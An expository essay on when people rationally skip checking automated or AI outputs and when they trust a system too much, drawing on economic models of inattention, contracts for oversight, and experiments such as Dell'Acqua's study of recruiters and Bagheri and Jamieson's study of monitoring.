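Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) prove in *Does AI Help or Harm?* that advice never lowers the average quality of a rationally inattentive person's decisions when the world can be in only two states, such as "this output is right" and "this output is wrong", but that it can when there are three. In their example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient. Treatment is worth 3 if the patient's condition is severe, 1 if the patient is at low risk, and −3 if the patient has a condition that makes treatment harmful. Without advice, the doctor finds it worthwhile to gather diagnostic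 information. Advice can make her confident enough to skip this, and her decisions then get worse on average because she lacks information that was valuable for them. This happens even though she understands the advice correctly, and she herself is better off once her saved effort is counted.

Hardly anyone solves equations like these at work. Estimating *e*, *d*, *L* and *c* for every output would take more effort than many of the checks, so it is reasonable to use a rule of thumb instead, such as "Check every payment above $1,000" if larger payments mean larger losses. In *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, Ortega and Stocker (2016) gave people puzzles under different time limits and found that they relied increasingly on choice patterns they had already learned as the limits got shorter. For someone who has used a reliable system for years, the learned pattern is probably to accept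 its output. Some habitual deference would then be a reasonable response to time pressure, at least while the system stays reliable.

*Costly Information Acquisition* (Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues, 2006) tested a rule of thumb in which people treat their next search for information as if it were their last. The rule *e* × *d* × *L* > *c* works in the same way, because it counts what a check may reveal about the present output but not what the user could learn about the system.

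This omission can be expensive. Suppose the clerk is about to receive 1,000 outputs from a new system and thinks there is a 90% chance that its error rate is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 10%. Her average estimate is 1.9%, so she expects each $1 check to save her $0.76, and under the rule she never checks. But 50 trial checks would have an expected net cost of only about $12, and they would usually reveal the worse system if she had it. On that system, each further check would save her an average of $3 more than it costs, for up to 950 outputs. A full optimiser would therefore make the trial checks, while a person following the one-step rule would skip them and might never discover that she should have been checking.

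### Can a cost explain any behaviour?

If a clerk skips a check that would have gained her $0.80 and a colleague makes the same check, an economist may conclude that checking cost her more than $0.80 and cost him less. If their behaviour is the only evidence of these costs, the explanation would fit anything they did, so it does not explain why either of them acted as they did. The idea of relative trust has a similar weakness when researchers apply it after the fact.

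Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, show that observing the same person in several situations can solve part of the problem, because some patterns of choice are inconsistent with every possible cost of attention. In their example, a person faces two problems, each with two equally likely states of the world, and a wrong choice pays nothing. In the low-stakes problem, a right choice pays 10 in either state, and she is right three-quarters of the time. In the high-stakes problem, it pays 10 in one state and 20 in the other, but she is right only two-thirds of the time.

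She is more careful in the low-stakes problem, where care raises her earnings less. Her extra care there raises her average earnings from 6.67 to 7.50, and since she chose to take it, it can't cost her more than 0.83. The same care would have raised her earnings from 10 to 11.25 in the high-stakes problem, but she chose not to take it, so it must cost her at least 1.25. These can't both be true, so rational inattention can't explain her behaviour.

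Caplin and Dean derive two general conditions from this kind of reasoning. People must make the best choice given what they have learned, and no swap of attention levels between problems can raise their total payoff. Some cost of attention can explain people's choices if and only if those choices meet both conditions.

Dean and Neligh tested these conditions in the laboratory. Participants saw red and blue balls on a screen and chose between actions whose payoffs depended on how many were red. There was no time limit, so anyone who found counting effortless could have counted the balls every time, but people generally didn't. When the researchers varied the reward for a correct choice, 81% of participants showed no significant violation of either condition, though Dean and Neligh acknowledge that this test was easy to pass. In another experiment, adding an option made participants more likely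 to choose one that was already available. This can happen if the new option gives people a reason to look more closely, but not if their attention is fixed.

The more specific theory based on Shannon entropy did worse. It predicts that the difficulty of telling two states apart won't matter if their payoffs are the same, but participants found it easier to distinguish 60 red balls from 50 than 51 from 50. They also typically responded less strongly to rewards than the theory predicts. These failures show that researchers can refute a cost explanation once they specify the form of the cost. Dewan and Neligh (2020) first test whether any cost of information is consistent with each participant's behaviour separately, and then try to describe that cost.

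Kool and colleagues consider the same objection in their work on mental effort. If people would rather avoid effort but it can also bring rewards, such as a feeling of competence, a psychologist could explain a preference for either the easy or the hard task. They reply that the theory still predicts people will choose the easier task when the rewards of the two are equal or very small. Their experiments tested that prediction and could have contradicted it.

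These tests work only if attention takes the same effort from one problem to the next. If an economist can explain a skipped check by saying that the clerk was tired that day, the explanation becomes irrefutable again. One way to prevent this is to measure the effort separately, for example with Westbrook and colleagues' method of pricing effort, and then predict whether the person will check.

To use the tests, researchers also need to know what people believe. Dean and Neligh could tell participants the probability of each state, but nobody tells a clerk her system's true error rate. Suppose the rate is 3% and she skips a check that would gain her $1.20 on average. The check may cost her more than $1.20, or it may cost her $1 and she may believe the error rate is only 1%. Researchers can't tell which from her choice alone.

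## When the person who checks does not bear the loss

The clerk in the earlier example loses $50 when she misses an error. Suppose the same error costs her employer $500. At an error rate of 2%, a $1 check that finds 80% of errors saves her only $0.80 on average, so she skips it. The same check would save her employer 0.02 × 0.8 × $500 = $8. Over 1,000 outputs, she misses 16 errors that checking would have caught, which costs her employer $8,000.

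She knows the error rate exactly, and it is below her 2.5% threshold for checking. If her employer had to cover her $1 of effort, it would want a check whenever the rate was above 0.25%. Between those two rates, she rationally skips checks that her employer would pay for. An employer who looks at those 16 errors may mistakenly conclude that she trusted the system too much.

### Delegation and checking as a worker's choice

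Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who makes two choices: how often to hand a task to an AI system, and how much effort to put into checking the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task by hand. A task that she delegates therefore turns out right with probability

*p*_AI + (1 − *p*_AI) × φ × *p*_H

where *p*_AI is the chance that the AI is right, φ is the chance that her check reveals an error, and *p*_H is the chance that she gets the task right by hand. More effort raises φ, but each extra bit of effort raises it by less.

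The worker and her institution each place their own value on the outcome. In the paper's main numerical example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution. The worker bears all of her effort, while the institution counts only 30% of it, for instance through the pay it must offer for a heavier workload. The AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%.

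Suppose a worker spends 2 units of effort on a task by hand and is poor at finding errors. If she delegates the task without checking the result, the chance of success falls by 10 percentage points. She loses 1.4 from the lower success rate but saves 2 in effort, for a net gain of 0.6. The institution loses 2.6 from the lower success rate and gains 0.6 from her saved effort, for a net loss of 2.

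Huang and colleagues prove that a worker does best by doing all her tasks by hand, delegating them all unchecked, or delegating them all and checking. She never mixes manual work and delegation because each extra task she delegates changes her utility by the same amount, so if delegating one task helps her, delegating all of them helps most. A poor checker therefore does everything by hand if a task takes her less than 1.4 units of effort and delegates everything if it takes more. A small change in her ability or the AI's can make her switch between the two.

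The institution can also end up worse off when a worker gets better at checking. Under the paper's formulas, a faster worker, who needs only 1 unit of effort to do the task by hand, does so until her checking ability reaches a certain level. She then switches to delegating everything and checking it with considerable effort. At the switching point, her checks find only about 35% of the AI's errors, and the chance of success drops from 75% to about 74%. This drop hurts the institution, but the worker is no worse off because delegating takes her less effort.

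The shift between unchecked and checked delegation is less abrupt. In this model, a worker who becomes good enough for checking to be worthwhile checks very little at first and more as she improves. Huang and colleagues also show that the jump away from manual work becomes gradual if each further increase in delegation is more burdensome than the last. The sudden shifts therefore depend partly on a hard-to-verify assumption about how burdensome workers find delegation.

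In one extension, the worker can be wrong about the AI's accuracy. She decides whether to delegate based on her own estimate, but the institution's results depend on the true accuracy. Overestimating the AI leads to more delegation and enlarges the range of workers whose output gets worse. Underestimating it leads to more manual work, which reduces both the gains and the losses from AI. Excessive trust therefore pushes behaviour in the same direction as a worker's private incentives, and an employer who sees only the errors can't tell which caused them. The difference is that excessive trust can make the worker herself worse off. Suppose the faster worker is a poor checker and believes the AI is right 70% of the time when the true figure is 65%. She delegates expecting to gain 0.3 but loses 0.4, so she would welcome being corrected.

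Huang and colleagues also fit their model to data on clinicians reading chest X-rays, which they describe as a way to derive its parameters, not a test of its causal claims. One clinician with 38 cases had a success rate of 44.7% alone and 39.5% with the AI's output, while the AI by itself had a rate of 36.8%. Her average time per case fell by about a third when she had the AI's output. That pattern would fit a worker who accepts lower accuracy to save time. But her success rate fell by only two cases, and a clinician who believed the AI too readily could have produced the same results.

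### Why better systems weaken the incentive to check

The expected gain from a check shrinks as the system improves. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organisation that wants both a good AI and an attentive employee. The AI identifies the best project with probability *E*, and the employee can make an effort to identify it too. If the AI has the final say, the employee's effort matters only when the AI fails, so the employee makes less effort as *E* rises.

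Under one simple assumption about the cost of effort, an employee working with an AI that succeeds with probability *E* succeeds with probability 1 − *E*. If the employee and the organisation want the same project, the chance that the employee or the AI finds it is *E* + (1 − *E*)². This is 100% with no AI, 75% when *E* is 0.5, and 91% when *E* is 0.9, so the organisation would do better with no AI than with any imperfect one. This example is extreme because an unaided employee always succeeds. The general result is weaker and more plausible, namely that an organisation may prefer a worse AI if employees cut their effort sharply in response to a better one.

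Athey and colleagues describe a case they call antagonistic AI. The employee has the final say, and the organisation biases the AI towards projects the employee would particularly dislike, so that the employee works harder to avoid having to rely on its recommendation.

Other models produce more favourable results. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, find that a larger and more capable AI always improves joint output if workers judge its capability accurately, and can reduce it only if they overrate the AI. The results seem to differ because of what workers do with the effort they save. Qi and Wang's workers have limited capacity and move that effort to additional projects, so the total number of successes rises, while the employee in the model by Athey and colleagues does less work. A hospital that gives its radiologists more scans when the AI improves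 is closer to Qi and Wang's model, and one that lets them go home early is closer to that of Athey and colleagues.

Even in Qi and Wang's model, the firm may want fewer projects and more care on each than the worker does, because the firm pays to run the AI on each project. This gap widens if the worker overrates the AI, but it can narrow if the worker underrates the AI and so puts more effort into each project. Correcting a worker's unjustified distrust could therefore reduce the firm's profit.

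### Paying people to check a reliable system

An employer might try to solve the problem by paying for accuracy. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argued in 2025 that this gets harder as AI improves, and called it the human-AI contracting paradox. According to *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Wharton's summary of their research, the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as errors become rarer. A rational manager might then delay adopting the AI, let it run unsupervised and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable one. The summary suggests that an AI would reduce the problem if it were predictably good at some tasks and bad at others, because people would know where to look for errors.

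*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) generalises the result, assuming that the employer can't see effort and that pay can't be negative. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, the expected payment needed to sustain any given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*e*, where *e* is the AI's error rate.

The clerk's case shows why. If her employer gives her a reward *R* for each correct output, she gains *e* × 0.8 × ($50 + *R*) from a check, and this must be at least $1. At an error rate of 2%, *R* must be $12.50. The employer would pay this on almost every output, including the 98% that were already correct, so it would spend more than $12 per output to gain $8. At an error rate of 0.2%, *R* would have to be $575.

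Yin and colleagues prove that under any rule based only on how accurate the outputs turn out to be, the payment must still grow without limit as the error rate *e* falls. Such rules include spot checks, payment for overall accuracy and comparison with other workers' answers. But the minimum payment grows only with the logarithm of 1/*e*. For a worker who values each dollar equally, it about doubles when the error rate falls from 2% to 0.02%, while the minimum for proportional pay rises a hundredfold. The theorem rules out a fixed budget that works for every error rate, but it doesn't establish how much the best scheme would cost at the error rates of actual systems.

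Their solution is for the employer to plant wrong AI outputs in a small, random share of tasks and pay the worker a bonus for each one she corrects. Because she can't tell which tasks these are, she has a reason to check all of them, and that reason depends on how many errors the employer plants rather than how many the AI makes. Suppose one in 20 of the AI outputs the clerk sees contains a planted error, and she loses nothing by missing one. The table shows what it would take to make her check.

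| AI's error rate | Clerk's gain from a check, without extra pay | Employer's gain from a check | Reward needed per correct output | Bonus needed per planted error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.80 | $8.00 | $12.50 | $6 |
| 0.2% | $0.08 | $0.80 | $575 | $23 |
| 0.02% | $0.008 | $0.08 | $6,200 | $25 |

The employer pays only for planted errors that the clerk catches, so the bonuses cost about $0.24 per output at the highest error rate and about $1 at the lowest. At an error rate of 0.02%, an employer that loses $500 from an error would pay about $1 per output for a benefit of less than $0.08, so the clerk is right to stop checking. The bonuses make sense at that rate only if an error costs the employer at least about $6,500.

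The scheme also fails if workers can recognise the planted errors, because they could then correct only those. Yin and colleagues suggest planting the AI's past mistakes, which look natural but may be scarce. They developed the scheme mainly for data labelling, where the employer can discard any planted error that a worker misses. A hospital would take a much greater risk by showing its doctors false readings of real patients.

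### When the employer does not bear the loss either

Employers can also skip checks at other people's expense. Suppose the error rate is 0.1% and an error costs the employer $500 and its client $5,000. A $1 check would save the employer $0.40 and the client $4 on average. The employer therefore has no financial reason to order the check or reward the clerk for making it.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) apply this reasoning to the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. More and more tasks then become cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. A firm that uses AI on these tasks without verifying the results keeps the savings, while others bear much of the harm from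 hidden errors, so skipping verification is rational for the firm.

Catalini and colleagues think this explains why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code were among the first AI products to spread widely, because users could judge the output in seconds. They also expect checking to get harder over time, because junior staff learn to recognise errors by doing the routine work that AI now takes over. Using one AI to check another may not help much if both have the same blind spots. These predictions come from a theoretical model and depend heavily on the assumption that verification remains tied to human time. Automated tests already let programmers find some errors without reading the code.

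Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules that make firms pay for the harm their systems cause. Such rules could give the employer a reason to want the clerk to check the system's output, but the employer would still have to motivate the clerk to do it.

### What the models assume

Like the model by Holstein and colleagues, most of these models rule out excessive trust by assumption, so they provide no evidence of how common it is. Athey and colleagues assume that everyone knows how capable the AI is. In the model by Yin and colleagues, the worker knows the AI's error rate and how much her effort improves her chance of correcting an error.

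The models also treat checking as a burden that people take on only for what they get in return. Kool and colleagues' card-deck experiments on mental effort support this only indirectly. None of the models accounts for the worker's conscience. A nurse who would feel terrible about harming a patient loses a lot from an error even if her employer never finds out, so her interests are closer to the patient's.

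The contracting problem arises because the employer can't see who checked. If software records what a worker opens, her employer can pay for checks directly. At an error rate of 2%, an extra $0.20 per check would be enough to make checking worthwhile for the clerk. Huang and colleagues find that such rewards make checked delegation more common in their model. However, a log of opened documents has the same weakness here as in an experiment.

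Huang and colleagues also assume that a worker who finds an error redoes the task just as well as she would have without seeing the AI's answer. If the wrong answer influences her when she redoes it, checking is worth less to both her and the institution than the model implies.

### An experiment with recruiters

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether people put in less effort when their AI is better. In his model, a recruiter can either follow the AI's signal or make an effort to learn the right answer for certain. She investigates only when the signal leaves enough doubt. She is always right with a useless AI, because she investigates every candidate, and with a perfect AI, because its signal is never wrong. With an AI in between, she sometimes follows a wrong signal, so a somewhat better AI can lead to worse decisions.

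Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual hourly rates, which averaged $40.25, and added a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew how good each applicant was at mathematics. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work alone or with an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or nearly 100% of the time, and he told those with an AI how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback after each decision. He analyzed decisions on the other 32 and excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

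The figures below add the estimated effect of each AI to the average for recruiters who worked alone.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy score including confidence (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
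| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI made slightly more correct decisions than those with the 85% AI, but the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). The difference is larger, but still borderline, on the score that includes how confident they were (*p* = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on statistical controls). A much clearer difference is that recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application. They did not click significantly more often to open sections of it, so they may have thought longer about much the same information.

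Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as those who had no AI, although the paper's title suggests that a good AI made people inattentive. The 75% AI did change how long people took. A bigger problem, which Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration*, is that recruiters with the 85% AI would have been right far more often if they had accepted all its recommendations. They rejected about 26 recommendations in 100, although only about 15 were wrong, so at least 11 rejections were mistakes. Dell'Acqua's model assumes that effort leads to the right answer, but recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time. For most of them, looking harder at the 85% AI's recommendations was probably not worth the effort, even for the employer.

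This makes the result hard to explain by excessive trust. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was supposed to be and still followed it too little. Even those who had read that their AI was right in more than 99% of cases rejected about 15% of its recommendations. The final questionnaire asked recruiters whether they trusted the AI, but the published results don't include the answers, so we can't tell whether those who trusted it more spent less time checking.

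Incentives don't explain it well either. At the average wage, the extra 11 seconds per application were worth about $4 over the 32 applications. If the bonus rose evenly with accuracy, one more percentage point of correct decisions would have earned $0.20. A recruiter who cared only about money should have accepted nearly everything from either AI. The extra time may have mattered little to them, however, since they had agreed to work for an hour at a fixed rate and the task seems to have taken most of them less than that.

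Collins also notes that one group read that the 85% AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other read that the 75% AI had performed "well" and made "some" mistakes. He suspects this wording mattered more than the percentages. If so, recruiters may have responded to a general impression of quality, which is closer to trust as a feeling than to a calculation of expected gain. Eight practice rounds could hardly have corrected that impression, because the better AI would have been right about 6.8 times on average and the worse one 6 times.

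Dell'Acqua offered every recruiter the same bonus, so the experiment shows how they responded to a description of the AI's quality, but not how they would have responded to bearing more of the employer's loss. To find out whether incentives were responsible, he would have had to vary what recruiters stood to lose from a mistake.

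## How to tell excessive trust from rational skipping

People decide whether to check by the error rate they believe a system has, since they rarely know the true one. If *b* is the error rate a person believes in, the rule for skipping becomes

*b* × *d* × *L* < *c*

Whether someone checks an automated system's output depends on their trust in it, meaning how reliable they believe it is, as well as the chance that a check finds an error (*d*), the loss from a missed error (*L*) and the time and effort the check takes (*c*). When someone skips a check, we can infer at most that they expected too little benefit to justify the effort, not whether their belief about the system's reliability was correct.

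### Two people who skip the same check

Suppose Anna and Ben each use an automated system, and each can make the same check as the clerk, which costs $1, finds 80% of errors and averts a $50 loss for each error found. Anna's system is wrong 2% of the time, and she knows it. Ben's is wrong 5% of the time, but he believes the figure is 0.5%. Anna expects a check to save her an average of $0.80, and Ben expects it to save him $0.20. Both skip it because they expect it to save less than it costs, so an observer would see the same behaviour.

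Skipping is the right choice for Anna, but over 1,000 outputs it leaves Ben $1,000 worse off than if he had checked everything, because each check would actually have gained him $2.

Now suppose a better screen layout halves the cost of a check to $0.50. Anna starts checking because she expects to gain $0.80 from each check. Ben still expects to gain only $0.20, so he doesn't. If the layout stays the same and someone tells them both the true error rates, Ben starts checking, but Anna still doesn't because she already knew them.

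### What each explanation predicts

The same reasoning gives predictions for other changes. Each row of the table changes one thing about the original situation, except the last, which describes a measurement.

| Change or measurement | Anna (correct estimate) | Ben (estimate too low) | Result that fits both explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check costs $0.50 instead of $1 | Starts checking | Keeps skipping | More checking when the cost falls below $0.20 |
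| A missed error costs $100 instead of $50 | Starts checking | Keeps skipping | More checking when the loss rises above $250 |
| Both learn the true error rate | Keeps skipping | Starts checking | No change in a person who doubts the figure |
| Other work that made up half the cost of a check goes away | Starts checking | Keeps skipping | More checking by people with less to do |
| Researchers ask for an estimate of the error rate | 2%, which is correct | 0.5%, a tenth of the true rate | Less checking by people who trust the system more |

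The last column matters because experimenters often report this kind of result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI systems that write software, cites experiments in which people engaged more with the task when verification took less effort. This shows that people weigh the effort of checking, but so does Ben, who would check if it cost him $0.10. The effect of effort is evidence against excessive trust only if people's estimates of the error rate were already about right.

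If people who trust their systems more also check them less, that doesn't show whether their trust is excessive. Suppose ten people each use a different system and know its exact error rate. Those with more accurate systems will trust them more and check them less, although nobody trusts too much.

Some people both trust a system too much and face a high cost of checking it. Carla believes her system's error rate is 1% when it is 2%, so she expects a check to gain her $0.40 when it would gain her $0.80. The check costs $1. She still skips it if the cost falls to $0.50 or if she learns the true error rate, and checks only if both happen. An experimenter who tried one change at a time would wrongly conclude that neither her belief nor the cost mattered. It is therefore better to vary the two independently, giving some participants an easier check, some accurate information, some both and some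 neither.

Averaging across participants can also hide the effect of telling them the true error rate. People who had underestimated the rate, like Ben, check more, while people who had overestimated it check less. If a group contains equal numbers of each, the information may seem to have no effect. Asking participants for their estimates beforehand would reveal the two groups, and asking again afterwards would show whether they accepted the figure. Ben may think that 5% is wrong, because he has probably seen hundreds of outputs cause no visible trouble.

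These tests also assume that each change affects only one term in the calculation. A warning that errors now have worse consequences may lead people to think that errors are more common, and a new "verify" button may make them wonder why the designers thought they needed one. Extra work leaves less time for checking, but it can also make people miss things without deciding to skip a check. And if trust is a feeling or a habit instead of an estimate, a person may ignore both the true error rate and a moderate drop in the effort of checking, which makes them look like Carla.

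People can also shorten a check instead of skipping it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models a worker who chooses how long to check each output and may underestimate the error rate. She checks less when she believes errors are rarer, whatever the relation between checking time and errors found. In one example, a worker who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes of checking per task, but the extra errors she misses leave her 33.5 minutes worse off overall. By the same formula, a worker who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses only about 7 minutes per task.

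In that model, a worker with correct beliefs also checks for less time when the system improves, and stops checking altogether once the error rate falls below some threshold. Shorter checks after an upgrade are therefore consistent with both excessive trust and rational skipping. The share of outputs with uncaught errors is better evidence. Under the model's main assumptions, a worker with correct beliefs cuts her checking just enough to keep that share the same. If it jumps after an upgrade, she has probably overestimated the improvement. A small rise is weak evidence of this, because under other assumptions about how checking finds errors, a worker with correct beliefs also lets slightly more errors through.

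### Moray's case against inferring complacency from missed failures

Psychologists faced a similar problem with complacency long before people checked the output of AI systems. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh concluded that participants working with reliable automation had become complacent. Their main evidence was that participants missed many of the automation's failures. Neville Moray, who had studied trust with Lee in the simulated juice plant, objected to this kind of inference. Even someone who monitors a system as well as possible will miss some failures, because nobody can look at everything at once.

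Suppose a warning stays on a gauge for 10 seconds and then disappears. An operator who looks at the gauge every 15 seconds will miss a third of the warnings. She could catch them all by looking every 10 seconds, but if the aircraft would then drift off course, looking every 15 seconds may be the better choice. In that case, she misses warnings because she also has to steer. Conversely, an operator who hardly looks at the gauge will miss no warnings on a day when nothing fails.

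Moray and Inagaki argued in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that researchers can't prove complacency without first specifying optimal behaviour. In 2003 Moray called monitoring complacent if it falls below the optimal rate, sceptical if it exceeds it, and "eutectic" if it is about right. Moray and Inagaki's argument was partly about fairness. In a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, they wrote that to call behaviour complacent is to "blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the real fault may lie in poor system design.

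This standard makes sense but is hard to apply. To calculate the optimal rate of checking, researchers must know how often the system fails, how long a failure remains visible, how much harm a missed failure does and what people give up by checking. Researchers can set most of these values in a laboratory, but in a real workplace they would usually have to guess. A rough guess is sometimes enough to judge whether people checked often enough, as in the case of the officers of the Royal Majesty.

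Even a correctly calculated optimal checking rate would not explain why someone checks less often. If the best rate is one look every 15 seconds and an operator looks every 40, she may believe the system fails less often than it does, or she may find looking more tiring than the researchers assumed. In the second case, she might not count as complacent if the optimum accounted for her effort.

### Bagheri and Jamieson's sampling model

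Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto tried to meet Moray's requirement. They had repeated the 1993 experiment with an eye tracker and measured participants' trust. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, they then calculated how often the participants should have looked at each part of the screen.

The task was a flight simulation called the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. Participants used a joystick to keep an aircraft inside a rectangle, controlled eight pumps to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, and monitored four engine gauges. When a gauge showed an abnormal reading, the automation normally reset it. If the automation failed, participants had 10 seconds to correct the gauge by hand. If they didn't, the gauge reset on its own and the program recorded a miss. Participants received no feedback about their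 misses.

The 24 participants each completed twelve 10-minute blocks with 16 malfunctions per block. The automation corrected 87.5% of the malfunctions for one group, leaving two failures per block, and 56.25% for another, leaving seven. For two more groups, it alternated between these levels. The group with a constant 87.5% correction rate detected the smallest share of failures and looked at the gauges least.

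To find the best way to divide attention, Bagheri and Jamieson assumed that a person can look at one window at a time, for one second. They gave each task an error score that ran from 1, if a person never looked at its window, to 0, if a person looked at it constantly. The score was the share of failures missed for the gauges, and the share of time spent outside the target range for the joystick and fuel tasks. They estimated how each score fell with more frequent looks by having people look at one window at a time to the beat of a metronome, then found the combination of looking rates with the lowest total score.

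With reliable automation, the best plan was to look at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, the aircraft every 1.5 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds. The best plan with unreliable automation was almost identical. A failure stays visible for 10 seconds no matter how rare failures are, so catching a given percentage of them takes the same number of looks.

Bagheri and Jamieson then applied the model to the eye-tracking data. The group with reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the other groups because it looked at the gauges too little. By Moray's standard, this could be complacency. But the group's monitoring, after getting worse over the first three blocks, began to improve, and by the eighth block it was comparable to that of the other groups. Since researchers expected complacency to grow with long exposure to reliable automation, Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that the trend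 was evidence against complacency.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. The improvement over time across all groups could have been chance (*p* = 0.09), and the reliable group continued to detect fewer failures. Late improvement also doesn't show that the earlier monitoring was adequate, since these participants looked too little for about an hour if the optimum is right.

The optimum is open to question. The model measures the percentage of failures missed, so missing both failures in a block with reliable automation counts the same as missing all seven with unreliable automation. Looking often enough to catch another 10% of failures would catch 0.7 more failures per block with the unreliable automation but only 0.2 more with the reliable one. A person who minds each missed failure equally therefore has less reason to look at reliable automation. A model that counted individual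 failures would set a lower optimal rate for the reliable group, and some of the apparent shortfall might disappear. The researchers had told participants that the three tasks were equally important, which gives some justification for using percentages. They also acknowledge that looking is less rewarding with reliable automation, and that their model penalizes "looking for nothing" only through what people miss elsewhere.

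Nobody could have achieved the optimal rates, because people also had to look away from the screen to use the keyboard. The model assumes that people check at regular intervals, although a sensible person would check the fuel more often as it approached a limit. The estimates came from only three people on the fuel task and five on the joystick. In all four groups, participants tended to look at the fuel too much and the aircraft too little. They controlled both by hand, so trust in automation can't explain this, and whatever did may also have affected how often they checked the gauges.

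The model poses a problem for this whole line of research because it implies that someone who looked at the gauges at the optimal rate would have noticed nearly every malfunction even without the automation. Bagheri and Jamieson therefore doubted that the task needed automating and suggested changing the simulation.

### Benchmarks for following AI advice

Appropriate reliance on AI is usually defined as accepting its correct advice and rejecting its wrong advice. Ziyang Guo and colleagues argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this definition leads to contradictions. When a person using an AI does worse than the AI alone, she seems to rely on it too little, since accepting all its advice would have been better. But if most of her mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, by the usual definition she relies on it too much. Both criticisms could apply to the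 recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment who had the 85% accurate AI.

Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when its answer differs from the one she would have given alone. They divide lost accuracy into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so one of them is right each time. The AI is right in 90% of the 50 straightforward cases and 30% of the 50 unusual ones. Always following the AI gives 60 right answers. Following it only in the straightforward cases gives 80, the best possible result if nobody can distinguish the cases any further. The doctor follows the AI 60 times, in 40 straightforward cases and 20 unusual ones, and gets 64 answers right.

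If she had still followed the AI 60 times but chosen the cases perfectly, she would have got 76 right. So of the 16 correct answers she lost, 4 are reliance loss and 12 are discrimination loss. She follows the AI too often, but persuading her to trust it less would address only the reliance loss, which is the smaller of the two.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people overrely on the AI. Participants followed it more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the performance they lost came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. In another reanalysed experiment, people had to spot fake hotel reviews,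 and the AI was so much better at this that they would have done best by always following it. An experiment like that can't show much about whether people know when to reject advice.

In the third experiment, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first moved the rate at which people followed the AI closer to the ideal, but didn't help them recognize when it was wrong.

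Guo and colleagues distinguish two causes that resemble Ben's and Anna's. People may misjudge how often the AI is right, in which case accuracy figures could help. Or they may judge it correctly but lack the motivation to process the information, in which case better incentives could help. But the two kinds of loss do not correspond to these two causes. If the doctor accepted every answer unread, she would get 60 right, and the entire loss of 20 would be reliance loss, whether she thought the AI was nearly perfect or didn't have time to read the cases.

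The framework can't distinguish excessive trust from rational skipping because it assumes that examining a case takes an ideal decision-maker no time or effort. It also assumes that people form their own answer and consult the AI's before deciding, but people who skip verification often never form their own.

The later model by Huang and colleagues does include the effort of checking and of correcting any errors found. If correcting an error cost Anna $10, a check would gain her $0.64 on average instead of $0.80. By this standard, people who skip checks because of the work involved are not making a mistake. But researchers need to know how effortful each person finds a check, which is much harder to measure than accuracy.

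A firm may prefer to set the limit by how many errors it can tolerate. *The Checking Problem* (2026) estimates how much of an AI tool's output reviewers in a regulated firm can leave unread without exceeding that limit. If the tool doesn't indicate how confident it is, they must read everything, because they have no basis for choosing what to skip. Requiring the tool to cite sources and state its confidence reduced the share they had to review to 49%, and errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the tool verify its own work reduced the share to 44%, but it took 2.3 times as long and errors exceeded the limit. An estimate made with hindsight understated the necessary reviewing by a factor of about 2.7. This is a reason to be wary when investigators who already know where the error was say that a check was obviously worthwhile.

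### Whether rational skipping is a bias

Anna does what is best for herself, but she misses errors that a careful reviewer would catch, and she would break any rule that limited wrong outputs to less than 2%. Whether to call her biased depends partly on which of these standards we use.

Anna isn't biased in the everyday sense, because her judgement is sound. Calling her biased suggests that she needs to think more clearly, but she would change her behaviour if checking were easier or errors caused bigger losses. However, "automation bias" can also describe a pattern of errors without implying a cause. Anna shows automation bias in this sense, because her mistakes all lean towards the system's output, and a customer who receives one doesn't care whether her decision to skip the check was rational.

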